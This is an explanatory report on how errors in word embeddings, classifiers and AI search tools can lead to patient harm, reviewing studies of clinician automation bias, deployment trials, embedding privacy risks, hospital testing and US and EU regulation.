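Suppose a new drug causes tremor, and a drug-safety team searches hospital notes for side effects, as researchers did in Denmark. Many nurses write "shaky hands", but the vector for "tremor" captures that phrase poorly, so the drug ranks twelfth when it should rank third, and the reviewers examine only the top ten. Doctors can still report the side effect, and regulators in other countries analyze their own data. If those checks fail too, the drug's label carries no warning, and patients keep taking it with no way of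 knowing that a word vector played a part.

The second route is a list of patients at risk. A hospital might use a classifier to list the patients with diabetes whom a nurse should call after discharge because their blood sugar has fallen dangerously low. If one patient's note says "low blood sugar" where most notes say "hypoglycemia", her score may end up just under the cutoff. The nurse would find out during the call if the program had listed someone by mistake, but nothing alerts the nurse to a patient it left out. That patient then depends on her own doctor to arrange the follow-up.

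In the third case, a surgeon asks a search program whether a patient takes a blood thinner. The program ranks a letter from 2023, in which a doctor stopped the drug, above a letter from 2026, in which another doctor restarted it. Both letters concern the right patient and drug, so their vectors are about equally close to the question. The language model summarizes the older letter accurately, but the surgeon gets the wrong answer. A link to the letter would show its date, and a pharmacist or the current medication list might reveal the mistake. If no one notices it, the patient may bleed heavily during the operation.

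Muhetaer and colleagues saw related failures in their tests on cancer consultations, including retrieved passages that were similar in meaning to the question but not clinically relevant. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* (Jamil, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish system that answers questions from hospital articles. The first passage it retrieved was relevant for 94.67% of test questions, and the first five always included a relevant one. Clinicians approve each answer before a patient receives it, so safety depends partly on whether they notice an answer that rests on the wrong passage.

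### Missed patients in two groups

A hypothetical example shows how unequal errors combine with clinicians' own vigilance. Two groups of 10,000 patients each include 500 people with a disease. A classifier finds 85% of the cases in group A and 75% of those in group B, so it misses 75 and 125. If clinicians independently catch a share *c* of the missed cases, the number who remain undiagnosed is

$$500\,(1-\text{recall})\,(1-c)$$

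With *c* at 80%, 15 patients in group A and 25 in group B remain. If clinicians defer to the program and look less carefully at patients it didn't flag, *c* falls:

| Share of missed cases that clinicians catch | Undiagnosed, group A | Undiagnosed, group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| 60% | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 40% | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| 20% | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 0% | 75 | 125 | 50 |

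In every row, group B has five undiagnosed patients for every three in group A, but the absolute difference grows fivefold from the first row to the last.

The table also shows when the program does more harm than good. Suppose that without it, clinicians would find 80% of all cases and miss 100 in each group. Group A is better off with the program even if clinicians defer to it completely. Group B gains nothing if clinicians catch only 20% of the cases the program misses, and is worse off if they catch fewer. A hospital that looked only at the total would not see this harm, because even with complete deference the two groups together would have 200 undiagnosed patients, the same as without the program.

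The example assumes that clinicians are equally good at catching missed cases in both groups, which may not be true. The classifier may miss patients because their notes are short or vague, and a doctor who relies on the same notes will also find those patients harder to identify. If clinicians caught 80% of the missed cases in group A but only 60% in group B, 15 patients in group A and 50 in group B would still be missed. The recall gaps that Zhang and colleagues measured on intensive-care records have several possible causes, but the same calculation applies whatever the cause.

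### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Experiments show that clinicians often follow wrong advice from a computer. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 invented cases, each with a recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). They rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale.

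The 50% figure probably doesn't apply to hospitals. The participants came from a paid online panel that didn't verify their licenses, and a real product that was wrong more than half the time would soon lose its users. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rate may have been slightly higher.

Physicians trained in the use of AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six written cases. They could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.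 Because the advice on their other three cases was sound, the loss on the cases with errors was probably larger than this average difference.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Explanations of the AI's advice may not help much either. Sebin and Sebin cite a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and images showing what had influenced the model did not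 significantly reduce this effect.

Evidence from real patients is more mixed. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared specialists' notes on patients who had or hadn't used a chatbot before the visit. They couldn't distinguish the two sets of notes, either with a classifier or by comparing five parts of the consultation, such as diagnosis and test ordering. This is evidence that the specialists didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong one, since a few copied errors would hardly change the average note.

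Clinicians also ignore good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had experts review 1,000 urgent warnings that a language model gave staff in Kenyan clinics. The experts considered 92% of the warnings safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe to some degree, but they judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Because so few warnings were unsafe, most of those responses must have been failures to follow sound advice, and telling staff to distrust such warnings could make care worse.

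All of these experiments concern advice that a clinician can see and question. When a patient is missing from a risk list, the clinician sees no advice to question, so the experiments may understate how often omissions go unnoticed.

### Evidence of harm to patients

Searches for incident reports, trials and deployment studies found no case in which investigators traced patient harm to an error in a word embedding or an embedding-based search. The errors described so far in classifiers and search programs come from laboratory tests. These tests establish the first condition for harm and sometimes suggest how the second might follow.

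The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because investigators rarely know which component failed. Sebin and Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about devices that use machine learning. Patients came to harm in 16% of the reports, but such reports seldom separate a fault in the model from faults in hardware, data transfer or use. They also don't show how many patients the devices served, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them.

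A similar fault has occurred in software that did not use embeddings. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) mentions errors in how software matched medical codes for QRisk2, a British calculator of the risk of heart attack and stroke. The fault resembles a wrong association in an embedding because the program gave medical codes the wrong meaning and passed the result to a risk score. The errors affected 270,000 people before anyone corrected them.

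A check can fail even after someone has spotted the error, as happened with a patient in London. Nolan (2025) reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that a healthy man in his twenties was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes. A summary in his record, written by an AI tool called Annie, listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, but he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. A spokesperson for the health service said a staff member had noticed the mistake but accidentally saved the uncorrected version. A nurse questioned the diagnosis the next day, so the harm seems to have been limited to worry and a needless invitation.

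The company didn't answer questions about the cause. The summary gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City", which suggests that the language model invented the text rather than copying it from another patient's record that a search had fetched. The cause is also unclear when AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations, make errors. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a scribe that replaced a prescribed drug with another of a similar name. Similar spelling can also cause errors in fastText vectors, but this mistake could equally have come from speech recognition.

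The best evidence on what happens after a wrong output comes from the Kenyan clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which staff had asked GPT-4o for advice through the record system. Physicians on the review panel followed the advice through several of the conditions for harm:

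| Stage | Consultations |
|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,469 |
| Advice included a potentially harmful recommendation | 115 |
| Clinician adopted it fully | 25 |
| Clinician adopted it partly | 42 |
| Follow-up found harm to the patient | 0 |

Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations at least in part. No harm occurred in 67 cases, but the true rate among such cases could still be as high as about 4%. The tool also reduced risks. There were safety concerns about the clinicians' own first notes in 547 consultations, and the tool's advice led to improvements in 118.

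Some of the model's errors were similar to the "MR" problem. For example, it expanded "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". However, this was a large language model, and the study doesn't link the error to any particular vectors.

The randomized trial at the same clinics followed in 2025. Agweyu and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the model's advice and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the advice and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that was not significant and reversed direction after adjustment for clinic and clinician. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the advice. The trial makes a large effect on treatment failure unlikely, but it was too small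 to detect rare harm. Simulations suggested that a study of modest effects on rare events would need more than 100,000 patients.

### An embedding-based screener in a hospital

One program that takes concept embeddings as input has been followed all the way from laboratory testing to patient outcomes. It screens hospital patients for opioid misuse, and the University of Wisconsin's hospital began using it on all adult wards in March 2023. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Software finds medical terms in a patient's notes and converts each into its UMLS identifier, so that "heroin misuse" and "history of heroin misuse" get different identifiers. A neural network then estimates the probability of misuse from the identifiers' vectors. If the estimate exceeds 0.05, the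 next clinician to open the record sees an alert recommending a visit from an addiction specialist.

The team left the software's negation module off, so a note that a patient "denies heroin misuse" probably yields the same code as a note that confirms it. The network would then have to distinguish the two notes using other codes, and test results suggest that it usually can. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* reports an AUROC of 0.99 for an earlier classifier of this kind at a second hospital.

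Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults*, compared eight months of the screener's use with the same months in the two previous years. The screener flagged 157 hospital stays, and its alert appeared 4,328 times. Clinicians dismissed 3,789 of the alerts (88%, though the paper reports 90.6%) without giving a reason. The alert led to a specialist visit in only 34 of the flagged stays. In the other 123, patients may have seen a specialist by the ordinary route or not at all.

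Overall, 1.51% of patients saw an addiction specialist, compared with 1.35% before. The researchers had aimed to show only that the figure would not fall, an easy standard to meet because doctors could still refer patients as they always had.

The benefit to patients is less certain than the publicity suggests. The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* reports that patients identified by the program and then seen by a specialist had 47% lower odds of readmission within 30 days. In the 2024 preprint, that figure compares all patients who saw a specialist after the launch with all who saw one before it. Only 34 of the 267 visits after the launch came through the alert, so something other than the alert probably explains much of the improvement. Readmissions among all patients didn't change.

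The study's main results cover specialist visits, readmissions and costs, but not how many patients with opioid misuse the program missed. So even this deployment can't show whether an error in the vectors left anyone untreated.

### When a correct association does harm

Even accurate vectors can harm patients by revealing their diagnoses. If the training notes contain names, the vectors may link a person to a diagnosis, and anyone who downloads the vectors could look for that link. Hospitals normally remove names before they share text, but no software finds every name.

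Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings*, tested the risk on 400,000 consultation notes from Canada. The data provider had already replaced the patients' names with invented ones. The researchers treated these as real and deleted 99% of them, to imitate good but imperfect name-removal software. This left 1,054 separate first, middle and last names, which belonged to 650 full names. They trained 88 sets of vectors with skip-gram, continuous bag-of-words and GloVe.

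First they tried to put the full names back together by ranking pairs of names by cosine distance and taking the 600 closest. With skip-gram and a window of nine words, 411 of the 600 pairs (68.5%) belonged to the same person. With a window of one word, only 51 did. A first and last name usually stand side by side in a note, so a wide window gives them mostly the same context.

Next they measured how far each patient's name was from the patient's own diagnoses and from everyone else's. They averaged the vectors of a patient's names and used the city-block distance, which adds up the differences between two vectors position by position:

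$$\sum_{j}|u_j-v_j|$$

Abdalla and colleagues expected a patient's name to be closer to that patient's diagnoses than to other diagnoses, but it was farther away with every method. They suggest that names cluster together and seldom occur within a few words of a diagnosis, so common diagnoses may end up closer to the cluster than rarer ones, though they call for more research on this explanation. An attacker could use a difference in either direction, as long as it is consistent. With GloVe, the difference was statistically significant for up to 70% of patients, but with skip-gram it was significant for no more than 8%.

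Finally, they simulated an attack that guessed the diagnoses farthest from each name. The first guess was right at most 8% of the time, and one of the first five was right at most 15%. In 1,000 rounds with randomly chosen diagnoses, the attack beat always guessing the most common diagnosis in only 51% to 62% of rounds. The vectors therefore revealed names much more readily than illnesses.

Abdalla and colleagues estimate that an attacker could recover the full names of up to 0.6% of patients and correctly link between 0.02% and 0.15% of patients to a diagnosis. In a hospital with a million patients, 200 to 1,500 people would be linked to a diagnosis. The attacker would first have to recognize which words in the vocabulary were names that the software had missed.

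The researchers recommend replacing names with other names instead of deleting them or, as MIMIC does, inserting a tag. A missed name is then hard to tell from the invented ones around it. They tested only static embeddings, so the figures don't apply to contextual models.

### Checks a hospital can make

Before buying a program, a hospital can test for the first condition for harm by replacing terms in its own notes with opposites, synonyms or local abbreviations, or by adding negations. A clinician decides beforehand which changes should affect the output. The altered notes have to make medical sense. Changing "hypoglycemia" to "hyperglycemia" in the note of a patient who received dextrose, for example, creates a contradiction, so a failure on that note is weak evidence of a flaw in the program.

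The next step is a silent trial, in which the program runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. The Wisconsin team did this with 100 patients' records before the launch. The screener found 93% of the true cases, with a confidence interval from 66% to 99%. Given the width of that interval, the sample probably had only about 14 true cases. Those were enough to show that the screener worked in its new setting, but far too few to compare groups of patients.

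A fair comparison takes many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recalls of 0.85 and 0.75 at the usual 5% significance level, the number of true cases needed in each group is about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.85\times0.15+0.75\times0.25)}{(0.85-0.75)^2}\approx 247$$

If 5% of patients have the disease, each group must include nearly 5,000 patients. Reviewers also have to examine at least a random sample of the patients the program didn't flag, because they can't find the patients it missed by checking only those it flagged. Small hospitals will need to pool their results with others.

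A silent trial doesn't show how staff will respond to the program's advice. Sebin and Sebin recommend testing users' reactions to incorrect advice before launch, and giving clinicians the time and authority to override it. They also advise hospitals to set limits in advance, such as a maximum error rate for each patient group, and to decide who will restrict or withdraw the program if it exceeds them. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that the full set of controls prevents harm.

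Monitoring has to continue because both patients and software change. Sebin and Sebin cite a risk model used across the US veterans' health system whose false alarms increased over time, and an analysis in which 45% of AI devices for radiology had received software updates. Updates to embedding models need particular care. Two separately trained models place the same word at unrelated positions, so a hospital that installs a new model has to recompute every stored vector. It also has to reset its similarity cutoffs, since scores run higher with some models than with others.

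Better records would make it possible to trace harm. Sebin and Sebin propose that each incident report include the software version, the input, the output, what the user did and what happened next. For a search program, the hospital should also keep the question and the ranked passages. Without them, investigators can't tell whether the search returned the wrong passage or the language model produced a wrong answer from the right one.

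### Rules in the United States and the European Union

Whether anyone outside the hospital has to check such a program depends largely on whether it legally counts as a medical device. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. A search program that displays its source passages may meet this condition more easily than a classifier that gives only a probability. In the experiments on wrong advice, people who could have checked the advice often didn't, which casts some doubt on the idea behind the exemption. For AI software that does count as a device, the FDA published draft guidance in 2025 on managing it throughout its life, including after updates.

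The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is stricter on this point. It places software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires an assessment by an outside body. Under the AI Act of 2024, AI systems that need such an assessment as medical devices count as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, examine training data for bias and keep logs. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, including later deadlines for high-risk systems, so hospitals need to check which duties currently apply.

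Britain has its own system, under which Annie was registered in class I, the lowest-risk category. Nolan reports that Annie's maker was seeking class IIa registration. Neither the American nor the European laws require testing with opposites or negations, so a hospital that wants such a test must ask the vendor for one or run its own.
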